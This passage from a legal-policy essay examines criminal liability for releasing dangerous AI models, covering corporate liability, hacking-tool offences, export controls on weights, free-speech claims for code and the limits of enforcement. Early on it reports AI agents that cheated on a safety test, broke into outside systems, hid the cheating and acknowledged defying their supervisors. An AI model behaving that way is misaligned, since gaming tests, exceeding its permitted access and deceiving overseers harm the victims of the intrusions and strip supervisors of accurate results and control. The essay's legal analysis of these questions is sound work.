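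The company might also point out that its rivals were no better. Anthropic reviewed its tests after the incident and found three intrusions that it had not noticed, and Meta made a similar disclosure. But common practice is not always a defence to negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried them at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

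Section 39 would probably not have applied, because OpenAI was using the agents itself and had not made them available to anyone else. In addition, the victims were companies, while section 39 protected individuals and their property.

### When the offender is a company

A prosecutor who charged OpenAI with an ordinary hacking crime would have to find a person whose act and state of mind the court could attribute to the company. Under the US doctrine of *respondeat superior*, a company is generally responsible for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English law is narrower, because the person must be a senior manager acting within their authority. Neither rule covers what the agents did in July, because no human employee carried out the attack.

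Slabe describes a proposal by the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis to change the rule. An AI system's conduct would count as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Courts would infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. They could then apply existing offences, so legislators would not have to write a new one for each new danger.

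Slabe has three objections to this. A company's precautions would not affect its guilt, because the court would treat the AI's act as the company's. Prosecutors might struggle to prove a pattern, since investigating such systems is complicated and expensive. They would also have to fit the AI's behaviour to the elements of a crime that legislators wrote for humans.

American law already ignores precautions, much as Slabe fears. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), an appeal court upheld the company's conviction after a purchasing agent threatened a supplier, although this was against company policy and his manager had told him not to. Slabe's point about patterns is less convincing for the AI agents. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors'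 instructions. Whether or not this amounts to a guilty mind, a court would have plenty of evidence to consider.

The benefit requirement is a more serious problem for Diamantis's proposal. OpenAI controlled the computers that ran the agents, but cheating on a safety test is of no use to a company that wants accurate results. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI benefited from the testing as a whole, and American courts interpret the requirement generously. That argument would fail against D, who controlled nothing after publication and gained nothing from A's attack. The rule therefore suits AI systems that companies operate themselves, but is of little use against the release of open weights.

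A court that convicts a company can do more than fine it. Slabe mentions orders to withdraw a model or withhold a capability, and probation that requires the company to set up a compliance programme supervised by outsiders. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act includes what its sponsors call a corporate death penalty. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, this would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and stop doing business permanently.

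Such a penalty is hard to reverse after a mistake. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by persuading employees to destroy documents about its client Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies and lost most of its staff. It had almost no business left by 2005, when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the judge had not made clear to jurors that they could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong. Dissolving D would also not recall its weights.

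### Which people go to prison

Only a person can serve a twenty-year prison sentence, and in a large company the relevant knowledge may be spread among several people. Suppose one of D's testers knew the model could disable hospital networks, a manager knew that the weights would go online on Friday, and the chief executive knew only that the launch was on schedule. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. This helps a prosecutor convict the company, but it does not show that the tester, the manager or the chief executive was reckless.

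American law has a broader rule that can make some company officers criminally liable for violations they did not commit themselves. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled against two presidents whose companies had broken food and drug laws. John Park ran a national supermarket chain that had rats in one of its warehouses. He was responsible because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, and he could have avoided conviction by showing that he was powerless to do so.

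Slabe uses these cases to show that his proposal has precedent in American law, but they are a much weaker precedent for severe sentences. Park paid a fine of $250. In 2016, an appeal court upheld prison sentences for two egg executives whose products had made many people ill, but each man's term was only three months. If Congress wants to threaten executives with 20 years, it should make prosecutors prove that each defendant personally knew about the danger and went ahead.

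Negligence can support longer prison terms when someone dies. Australian workplace manslaughter offences, which Slabe led the introduction of as a policy adviser there, carry up to 25 years in prison for officers whose negligence causes a death. But an employer can see that a machine in its own factory has no guard. D's executives would have to predict what a stranger might do with a model after another stranger had altered it, so a jury should be slower to call their mistake criminal.

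Junior employees need protection too. An engineer might upload D's weights on her manager's orders, having heard that the tests found nothing. A strict liability offence would cover her because she did the forbidden act. An offence that required recklessness would not, and legislators could make certain of this by limiting the offence to people with the authority to stop the release.

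## What do existing crimes of supplying tools and information show?

No court has yet applied any of the proposed AI offences, but many countries already punish people for supplying hacking software, bomb-making instructions or printable guns. To tell dangerous suppliers from innocent ones, legislators have relied on the supplier's purpose, the tool's design, the type of item and whether the supplier had a licence.

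### What the supplier wants or expects

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, is the model for many national laws on hacking tools. It requires states to criminalise producing, selling or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for offences such as breaking into a computer. The supplier commits the crime only if they intend the program to be used for such an offence. The article also protects people who supply programs for authorised testing.

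According to the convention's explanatory report, the drafters thought an offence covering only programs designed exclusively for crime would be too hard to prove. They also decided against covering every program that a criminal could use. They compromised on "primarily", which they expected to exclude most programs with both lawful and criminal uses. D would escape liability both because D's model has lawful and criminal uses and because D did not want anyone to attack a hospital.

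The United Kingdom went further in section 3A of its Computer Misuse Act 1990, which applies regardless of what the article was designed for. It is a crime to supply any article, including a program or data, intending someone to use it for a hacking offence or believing that someone is likely to. Either offence carries up to two years in prison.

A prosecutor who relied on belief would not have to show that D wanted an attack, but "likely" is ambiguous when a developer gives the same program to a great many people. Suppose that a million people download D's model and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it to break into a computer. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

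1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

If the "article" is the model as a whole, criminal use is almost certain, and the offence could cover the publisher of nearly any popular programming tool. If each copy is a separate article, the chance that a given copy will be used criminally is only 0.001 per cent. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether a program has wide legitimate use, and whether the supplier sent it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. The model's legitimate uses would count in D's favour, but posting it openly would count against D.

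In *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994), a case about a shop that sold drug pipes, the US Supreme Court held that the seller had to know that customers in general were likely to use the goods with drugs, but not what any particular customer would do. Under that standard D would be innocent, since only about ten of a million users would be intruders, but someone who sold a tool almost entirely to fraudsters would be guilty.

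Section 202c of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime to prepare certain hacking offences by making or distributing programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. Security workers worried that this might cover their ordinary tools, and three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court: the head of a security company, a computer science professor and a Linux user. In 2009 the court declined to hear the complaints because it saw no real risk of prosecution.

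The court reached that conclusion by reading the section narrowly. Somebody must have developed or modified the program intending it to be used for crime, and there must be outward evidence of that intention. It is not enough that the program is suitable for crime. The evidence could be that the program has no sensible lawful use, or that its advertising is plainly aimed at criminals. WormGPT, a chatbot whose seller promoted it on a hacking forum in 2023 as free of ethical limits, might meet this test even though it could also write ordinary emails. U's version would be harder to judge if he had posted it without explaining what it was for.

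American law treats instructions for weapons similarly. 18 U.S.C. 842(p) makes it a crime to distribute information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give the information to a particular person, knowing that he intends to use it for such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The Justice Department advised Congress in 1997 to require intent or knowledge so that the law could survive a free-speech challenge.

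Intent can be hard to prove even when a speaker addresses an audience in person. The animal-rights activist Rodney Coronado told an audience in San Diego how he had built a firebomb, and in 2007 a jury could not agree whether he had meant anyone to copy him. He later pleaded guilty and received a year and a day in prison. A developer that published a model able to explain how to make a virus would be even harder to convict, because the developer would know nothing about the people who downloaded the model. Prosecutors would also have to persuade a court that model weights are "information" about weapons.

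### What the tool is for

Other laws concentrate on the tool. Since 1998 the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act has prohibited trafficking in technology that defeats the digital locks on films, books and other works. The ban covers a product if any one of three things is true:

- its maker designed or produced it primarily to defeat the locks;
- it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from defeating them;
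- the supplier markets it for that use, or knowingly works with someone who does.

Breaking this rule is a crime only if the offender acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries up to five years in prison. Just Security explains that in regulatory fields such as copyright and export control, prosecutors may have to prove that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful. This requirement can decide a case. In 2002 a jury acquitted ElcomSoft, a Russian company that had sold a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's e-books. There was little dispute about what the program did, but selling it was legal in Russia, and the company said it had not meant to break American law.

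D's model would pass all three parts of the copyright test if the test applied to hacking. D designed the model for many tasks, it has valuable lawful uses, and D's licence forbids harmful ones. A design test has the same weakness as Simester and von Hirsch's core function test, because neither takes account of how much harm a useful product can do.

The existing offence closest to releasing a dangerous AI model is section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). It criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence covers downloadable weights and hosted models. The maximum sentence is five years.

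In a factsheet also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the government says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". It targets offenders who retrain ordinary models on abuse images, or on pictures of one particular child, and sometimes sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims. On the government's reading, a person who retrained a general image generator such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make abuse images would be guilty, but the generator's developer would not. The factsheet isn't law, and section 72 does not contain the word "primarily", but the section does refer to what the thing was made or adapted for, which supports the government's reading.

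The Act also protects some people who handle these models innocently. A supplier has a defence if he proves that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what he was supplying. A website that stores users' files is not liable if it did not know about the generator and promptly removed it on finding out. A director is personally guilty only if the company committed the offence with the director's consent or connivance. Under a separate power, ministers can authorise organisations to possess such generators for testing, because a researcher might otherwise commit a crime by studying one.

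The UK offence, in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, is not yet known to be in force. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but section 72 was not among the first provisions to take effect, which the law firm DWF covers in its guide for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act*. On 25 August, the official online text of the Act still listed the section as prospective, with no starting date.

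The offence would be hard to adapt to cyberattacks. Nobody has a lawful business reason to retrain a model on pictures of child abuse, so the training data can show what the model is for. A collection of software flaws doesn't show a model's purpose, because the model can learn from the same examples how to repair a hospital's network and how to break into it.

### What the item can do

New Jersey's ban on printable-gun files applies regardless of the supplier's purpose. Since 2018, the state has made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers computer-aided design files and similar code that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Delaware has a similar ban.

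Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, argued that nobody could tell what "may be used" meant, because a file useful to one programmer may be useless to another. The Third Circuit, a federal appeal court, rejected this argument in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). It held that the question is whether the file can program a printer to make a gun part, regardless of the file's other uses or the user's skill. This may be hard to prove in some cases, but a law is not vague merely because experts disagree about the facts. The high standard of proof protects the defendant if the evidence is doubtful.

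This ruling helps a legislature that wants to ban models by their abilities, because a criminal statute can be clear and still require technical evidence. It gives less support to a ban on any model that "may be used" for a cyberattack. A gun file and a printer produce much the same object for everyone, but a model's output depends on the user's questions, the other software connected to it and how much the user retrains it. Defense Distributed's complaint about users' different skills failed because New Jersey's law did not depend on those skills. An AI ban would depend on them unless it fixed the test conditions.

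A ban on a type of item also covers people with good reasons for having it. New Jersey deals with this partly by exempting licensed manufacturers. A ban on models that can break into networks would need a similar exemption for hospitals and security companies.

### Permission to export

Licensing systems list restricted items and require official permission to supply them. Under the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which destinations or users. A person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Prosecutors do not have to prove that an exported item hurt anyone.

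In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the export control list for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not apply to weights that anyone could download, or to closed models less powerful than the best open one. Officials said that at the time the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks.

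The exemption meant that a company could need a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign laboratory, but not to publish them worldwide. The rule was therefore much better suited to protecting commercial secrets than to preventing dangerous releases.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and told officials not to enforce it. Accounts differ on whether the Commerce Department formally removed the rule from the regulations. Many describe it as rescinded, but a June 2026 analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), refers only to a policy of non-enforcement.

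The department used a different power on 12 June 2026, when its letter to Anthropic led the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The letter required a licence for foreign users, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. A second letter on 26 June exempted those employees and certain trusted partners for Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

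The letter's legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown, the department claimed two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows officials to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter restricted foreigners from every country and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

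It was also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer does not receive the underlying code or technology. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. A customer who types questions into a hosted model does not receive the model, whereas export law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, developed around sending an identifiable item from one party to another.

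Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. In July, the head of the department's export bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). If Anthropic had defied the letter, a prosecutor could easily have shown that it knew about the restriction. The company could still have argued at trial that the restriction was unlawful, and a jury would have been deciding its guilt while judges were still deciding what the department had power to control.

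Even if the department can license hosted models, it has much less control over open weights. Export regulations generally exempt software that its owner has released to the public without restrictions. D could rely on this exemption after uploading its model, unless officials changed the rules first. Changing them would revive a dispute from the 1990s, when the government required licences to publish encryption software and programmers claimed a right to free speech.

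### When code counts as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, but how strongly depends on what a law restricts. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws often fail this test. Intermediate scrutiny typically applies when a law restricts speech only as a side effect of controlling something else. It is easier to satisfy, because the government needs only an important reason and must not restrict more speech than necessary. If something is not speech, the First Amendment does not apply.

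Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence and refused him one. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of appeal judges ruled that his source code, the version that programmers write and read, was expression, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas precisely to one another. They found that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion over what scientists could publish. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so the opinion has no legal force, although lawyers still cite it.

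In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court went further and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. The case concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption code to show how computers work. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes computers do things, the court chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back to the lower court to apply it.

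*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows that a court can uphold a ban on distributing code even if code is speech. Eric Corley's magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that programmers could communicate through the program, but upheld an order against posting it because copyright law bans trafficking in such tools. The ban applied because the program could unlock a disc, not because of any idea it expressed.

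Defense Distributed relied on these cases against New Jersey, and the Third Circuit read them more narrowly. It agreed that code can be speech, but held that a publisher must first show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. It said judges should consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, how people use it and what it expresses. The court rejected the comparison with music because a score cannot perform a task by itself. It also cited the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that nobody has a free-speech right to rob a bank, even to teach someone else how to do it.

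Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files did or communicated. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* notes that the court did not rule that all gun design files are unprotected. The decision still makes a publisher's task harder, because in New Jersey the publisher must first prove that there is speech to protect, whereas under *Junger* the government has to justify its restriction of source code. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal commentary, treats the new test as an obstacle for the company.

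The Jersey Vindicator reports that the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026, so its ruling stands unless the Supreme Court intervenes. Defense Distributed (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court in August, arguing that appeal courts now disagree and asking whether communicative code is covered automatically or only with further evidence that it is expressive.

### Are model weights speech?

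Encryption code differs from model weights in that people can read it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are mainly instructions for machines. A programmer can read a few lines of Python and see what they do, but even an expert learns almost nothing from billions of numbers without running the model or analysing it with other software. Kerr's bank example also applies here, since publishing a model may be the best way to show how it works and still not be speech.

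Rozenshtein allows exceptions. The First Amendment would apply if someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, though the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. Restricting weights might also violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, as a ban on selling a video game would. He thinks this is rarely a problem because most people use hosted models. That answer is weaker if a ban also covers hosted services. During the June restriction, Anthropic's customers could not use Fable 5 at all, though they could still use other models.

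In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that an automated training process produces the weights, so no human writes them. They conclude that weights are almost never anyone's expression.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) replies that developers make many choices about what a language model learns. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that compiling other people's speech can itself be expression, even when software does some of the work. Paradis considers a language model such a compilation. He doesn't think it matters that nobody can read the weights, because nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either,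 and the music on it is still protected.

The comparison with a compact disc is a good answer to the claim that unreadable numbers can never be speech. But a disc plays back a recorded song, while a model produces new text that its developer may never have imagined. D's choice of training data may express a view about the world, yet A downloaded the model to break into hospitals. Paradis is most persuasive about laws that would let officials punish the opinions in a model's output. He describes how Chinese regulators check whether models' answers are politically acceptable, and an American law with that aim should face strict scrutiny. A law based on whether a model can take over a test network has a different aim and looks more like the law in *Corley*.

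Even Paradis accepts that the government can regulate AI systems. He thinks the algorithms that run a model deserve less protection than the weights, and that laws against generating instructions for illegal drugs or murder for hire would have legal support. He notes that national security laws sometimes survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training or advising foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes.

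Legal writers also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects what models write. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers exercise editorial control when they train a model and set its limits. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no free-speech right to receive it. Salib also thinks AI output isn't protected speech, but he thinks the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to tools that help people speak and listen, as it does to loudspeakers. If Barthold is right, a release ban could violate the rights of users as well as developers, although a ban aimed at computer intrusion would be more likely to survive a legal challenge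 than one aimed at answers officials dislike.

If model weights are speech, requiring a licence before publication could be harder to defend than punishing a dangerous release afterwards. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing before anyone has decided whether the publication is lawful. Even so, in 1979 a federal judge ordered a magazine, *The Progressive*, not to print an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case after a newspaper published similar information. A licensing rule would have a better chance if it set clear standards, gave officials a short deadline and let the developer appeal quickly to a court, since the *Bernstein* judges objected to a system without these limits.

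### Tests for a general-purpose model

The tests give different results for D's model, U's altered version and a program built and sold for hacking. The table shows the results if legislators applied each test to cyberattacks. It doesn't account for free-speech defences.

| Test | D's model | U's version | Program built and sold for hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier intends a crime | Not covered | Covered only if U wanted people to use it for crime | Usually covered |
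| The supplier believes criminal use is likely | Unclear, because of the number of users | Covered if U expected criminals to be typical users | Usually covered |
| Someone designed or adapted it for crime | Not covered | Depends on why U altered it | Covered |
| It has a listed ability | Covered if it reaches the threshold | Covered if it reaches the threshold | Not covered if it is too weak |
| The supplier lacks a required licence | Covered if D has no licence | Covered if U has no licence | Covered only if the licence rule includes it |

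Intent is a fair test for deliberate helpers, and it justifies long prison sentences because it identifies people who want the harm. The test also works for general-purpose models, just as a car dealer can be guilty if he sells a car in order to help a bank robber. But intent cannot be the only test in a law meant to prevent reckless releases, because D could know how dangerous its model was and still not want anyone to use it to cause harm.

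A design test fails for D's whole model but may work for a change that somebody made to the model. The UK offence covers changes because it applies to things "adapted" for abuse images as well as things made for them. Suppose U's version completed 60 per cent of a set of attack tasks, up from 5 per cent for D's original, and was no better at defensive tasks. This would be strong evidence that U had adapted the model for attacks. If his version had improved just as much at finding and repairing flaws, the scores would not show why he made the change, and a prosecutor would need other evidence, such as messages in which he offered it to criminals.

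Only a rule that lists the ability or requires a licence clearly covers D. Listing the ability is the better basis for a ban if testers can measure it reliably and almost nobody needs the model for lawful work. Models that can break into networks do not meet the second condition, so a licence suits them better. Officials could approve a release to vetted hospitals but refuse permission to publish the weights, an arrangement similar to New Jersey's exemption for licensed manufacturers.

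## Could the ban be enforced against many actors?

A ban on releasing dangerous models loses the support of the Harm Prevention Principle if developers can safely ignore it, although the Harmful Conduct Principle may still give a reason to keep it. Even if police catch almost nobody, they will spend money on failed investigations. If the state can only condemn reckless developers without stopping them, it has a weak case for threatening them with 20 years in prison.

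A ban can work without many prosecutions. Large companies have lawyers, investors and insurers who will usually insist that the company obey a clear criminal law, even if no one has yet gone to prison under it. The ban would be harder to enforce against people who have less to lose or who can hide.

### From upload to conviction

Officials first have to notice the release. This is easy when D announces a new model to win customers, but much harder when U posts an altered version under a dull name among the millions of models on Hugging Face. Suppose officials screen 200,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. Their automatic test catches all 20 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Officials would then have about 2,020 models to examine, and 99 per cent of them would be harmless. This screening would also miss U's file if he sent it privately to members of a criminal forum.

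Investigators then have to find out who made the release. D publishes under its own name, while U can open an account with a throwaway email address and disguise his location. Investigators could show that U started from D's model by comparing the two sets of weights, but a great many people may have downloaded that model. Their best hope may be that U makes a mistake, such as paying for rented computers with his own bank card.

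A court also needs power over the defendant. The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia or China, according to TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*. Extradition treaties usually cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries, so a country that allowed open release could refuse to hand U over. A new United Nations convention on cybercrime needs 40 ratifications to take effect and had three by mid-2026. Some suspects abroad end up in American prisons, including a ransomware negotiator extradited from Georgia and a hacker extradited from Morocco. But the alleged administrator of LockBit, a group that has extorted more than $500 million, is believed to be in Russia, two years after American prosecutors charged him.

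The prosecutor must then prove what the model could do. The evidence is unusually good in one respect, because experts can retest the published file and show that it is identical to the one the defendant uploaded. The defence can still dispute the test conditions, and the defendant can say he thought his changes only stopped the model from refusing harmless requests.

The chance of a conviction is the product of the chances at each step, if each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With invented figures for noticing the release, identifying the person, bringing them to court and proving the case:

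- for D, 100% × 100% × 100% × 60% = 60%
- for U, 50% × 30% × 40% × 60% = 3.6%

### How rarely police catch hackers

Hardly any country has made it illegal to release dangerous AI capabilities, so nobody has statistics on the offence. Computer crime is a rough guide to what would happen to people like U, since hackers also work online, often under false names and from abroad.

*To Catch a Hacker*, by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, estimated that American police made fewer than 1,000 arrests for computer crime in 2016, equal to about 0.3 per cent of the almost 300,000 complaints the FBI received. If only one victim in six reports the crime, the true rate may be nearer 0.05 per cent. By comparison, police cleared about 18 per cent of property crimes and 46 per cent of violent crimes that year. The computer crime figures do not give the chance that a particular hacker escapes, because they combine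 incomplete records from several agencies and one arrest may stop someone responsible for hundreds of incidents.

Convictions are rare too. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024) counts 525 people whose federal offences involved hacking techniques from fiscal year 2014 through 2021, or about 66 a year.

British figures are similar. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates that people in England and Wales experienced about 692,000 computer misuse incidents in the year to March 2025. In roughly the same period, 197 offences under the Computer Misuse Act reached a first court hearing, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025). That is about one for every 3,500 incidents. The comparison is loose because the ONS survey does not cover attacks on businesses and one defendant may face several charges.

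These rates are probably too pessimistic for releases, because hackers want to go unnoticed, while people who publish a model usually want others to download it. The rates are almost no guide to D's case, because D's name is on the model.

### Longer sentences or more arrests

On the simplest version of Becker's calculation, quadrupling U's sentence deters him as much as quadrupling the chance that he serves it. Lengthening the sentence is also much cheaper for a legislature than hiring investigators. But the American criminologist Daniel Nagin, reviewing research in *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

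Nagin relies mainly on five studies. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors took gun crimes by people with felony records to federal court, where sentences were far longer, but this had no apparent deterrent effect. In Florida, offending barely fell when young people turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. In a national survey, young men who reached adult age thought they were about 5 percentage points more likely to go to jail for stealing a car, yet there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

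California's "three strikes" law had some effect. People with two strikes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, were arrested about 20 per cent less often than similar people with one strike. The extra years in prison probably still cost far more than the prevented crimes would have. Another study looked at people who had not paid court fines. Many paid when they faced imminent and almost certain jail time, even if it was short.

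Nagin infers from this that a short sentence can deter, but that lengthening an already long one adds little deterrence, "possibly zero". The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) gives American policymakers the same advice, but it isn't independent support because it draws on Nagin's earlier work.

None of these studies involved software engineers or company directors, who may plan further ahead than a young car thief. But Nagin also notes that people who are arrested can lose friends, work and social standing whatever the court later decides, and these losses may be worse than the sentence. D's executives have a great deal to lose, so a maximum of two or three years would probably deter them if prosecution was nearly certain. Raising the maximum from 5 years to 20 would do little to deter someone like U, who expects never to be caught. Supporters of the 20-year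 terms in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act therefore need to argue that offenders would deserve them.

### What happened to banned files

Arresting U would not delete his model. American courts and officials have tried to suppress files that people had already copied, with poor results.

In 2000 a federal judge in New York ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop posting DeCSS, the DVD-unlocking program at issue in *Corley*. His later opinion, S.D.N.Y.'s *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), says the defendants turned to "electronic civil disobedience" by linking to many other sites that still offered the program. He then banned the links as well. Linux Today's *A bug in the legal code?*, which reprints part of a *Salon* report, says copies were still plentiful nearly four weeks after that ruling. The magazine had replaced its links with a list of more than 200 addresses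 that readers could paste into a browser.

The film studios disputed the claim that a ban was futile. Their lawyer, Leon Gold, argued in a post-trial brief that the defence had kept suggesting DeCSS was "everywhere" without proving it. A program on obscure websites is also harder to get than one in a shop, and the law did work against shops. The American company 321 Studios sold popular software for copying DVDs until courts ordered it to stop, and it closed in 2004.

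Much the same happened with printable guns. When the State Department told Defense Distributed to remove its plans for a plastic pistol in 2013, people had already downloaded them 100,000 times in two days, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The company's founder, Cody Wilson, took the plans down but warned that it might be impossible to remove them from public access altogether. The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, refused to delete its copies, and ABA Journal reported that the plans were by then on foreign sites beyond American control. In 2018 a judge in Seattle ordered the company to stop publishing its files, and gun-rights activists began distributing them from another website (Fortune, 2018).

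These episodes show that the files survived, but they do not measure how much harm the bans prevented. Some people who would have printed a gun using files from a well-known website may not have bothered to look for them elsewhere.

The weights of a large model are also much harder to pass around than DeCSS, which was short enough to print on a T-shirt. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and would need about 22 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. Few people own computers that can run it. These limits slow casual copying, but they would not stop a criminal gang, and they give little protection against smaller models.

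### Hosting sites and computing power

A state may do better to concentrate on the companies that store and run models, because large files have to be stored somewhere. Hugging Face can remove a model within minutes of an order and block anyone who uploads the same file again. But if an uploader changes a few of the model's weights, the file will no longer match the blocked one, and the site would have to test what the new version can do. Some downloaders would also move to file-sharing networks, where no company holds the only copy.

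Police already take down the servers of hackers they cannot arrest. In February 2024 an international operation took down the ransomware group LockBit's servers in ten countries, and ransom payments to the group fell by 79 per cent in the following months, according to TechTarget. But the number of active ransomware groups rose from 98 in 2024 to 138 in 2025. Shutting down the largest supplier can temporarily reduce the harm without ending the trade.

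Another option is to control access to computing power. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), argues that this is the only realistic way to enforce limits, because advanced chips are scarce and traceable, whereas software can be copied at almost no cost. This is persuasive for companies like D, which need thousands of chips to train a model. But U needs only a few to retrain one, and smaller models can also cause grave harm. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* points out that people make child sexual abuse images with models that have far fewer than the 10 billion parameters in the government's definition of a dangerous model.

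Companies that rent out computers could check their customers' identities, which would make it harder for attackers to run a large stolen or modified model. But these companies usually do not inspect what customers run, and customers such as hospitals would have good reason to object if they did. An attacker could also use somebody else's account.

### Twenty developers or two hundred

How well a ban works depends heavily on how many people could break it. Suppose, as before, that 20 developers could each publish a certain dangerous model, and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. A ban that completely deters 90 per cent of them leaves 2 who might still publish it, but would leave 20 if there were 200 developers.

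| Capable developers | Yearly chance of a release without a ban | Yearly chance if the ban deters 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 64% |

With 200 developers, the ban would have to deter 99 per cent of them to reduce the chance to 10 per cent, and few criminal laws deter that large a share of potential offenders.

The calculation is also generous to the ban, because it assumes that the developers who obey are as likely to have published as those who don't. Suppose instead that 18 of the 20 are careful, with a 2 per cent chance each, and that the other two are reckless, with a 30 per cent chance each. Without a ban, the chance of a release is about 66 per cent. If the ban deters only the 18 careful developers, the chance falls to 51 per cent:

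1 − 0.7^2 = 51%

Stopping just one of the two reckless developers would reduce the chance by about as much as deterring all 18 careful ones.

Falling costs will increase the number of people who can produce any given capability. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in a little over two years, even if computers became no cheaper:

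8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

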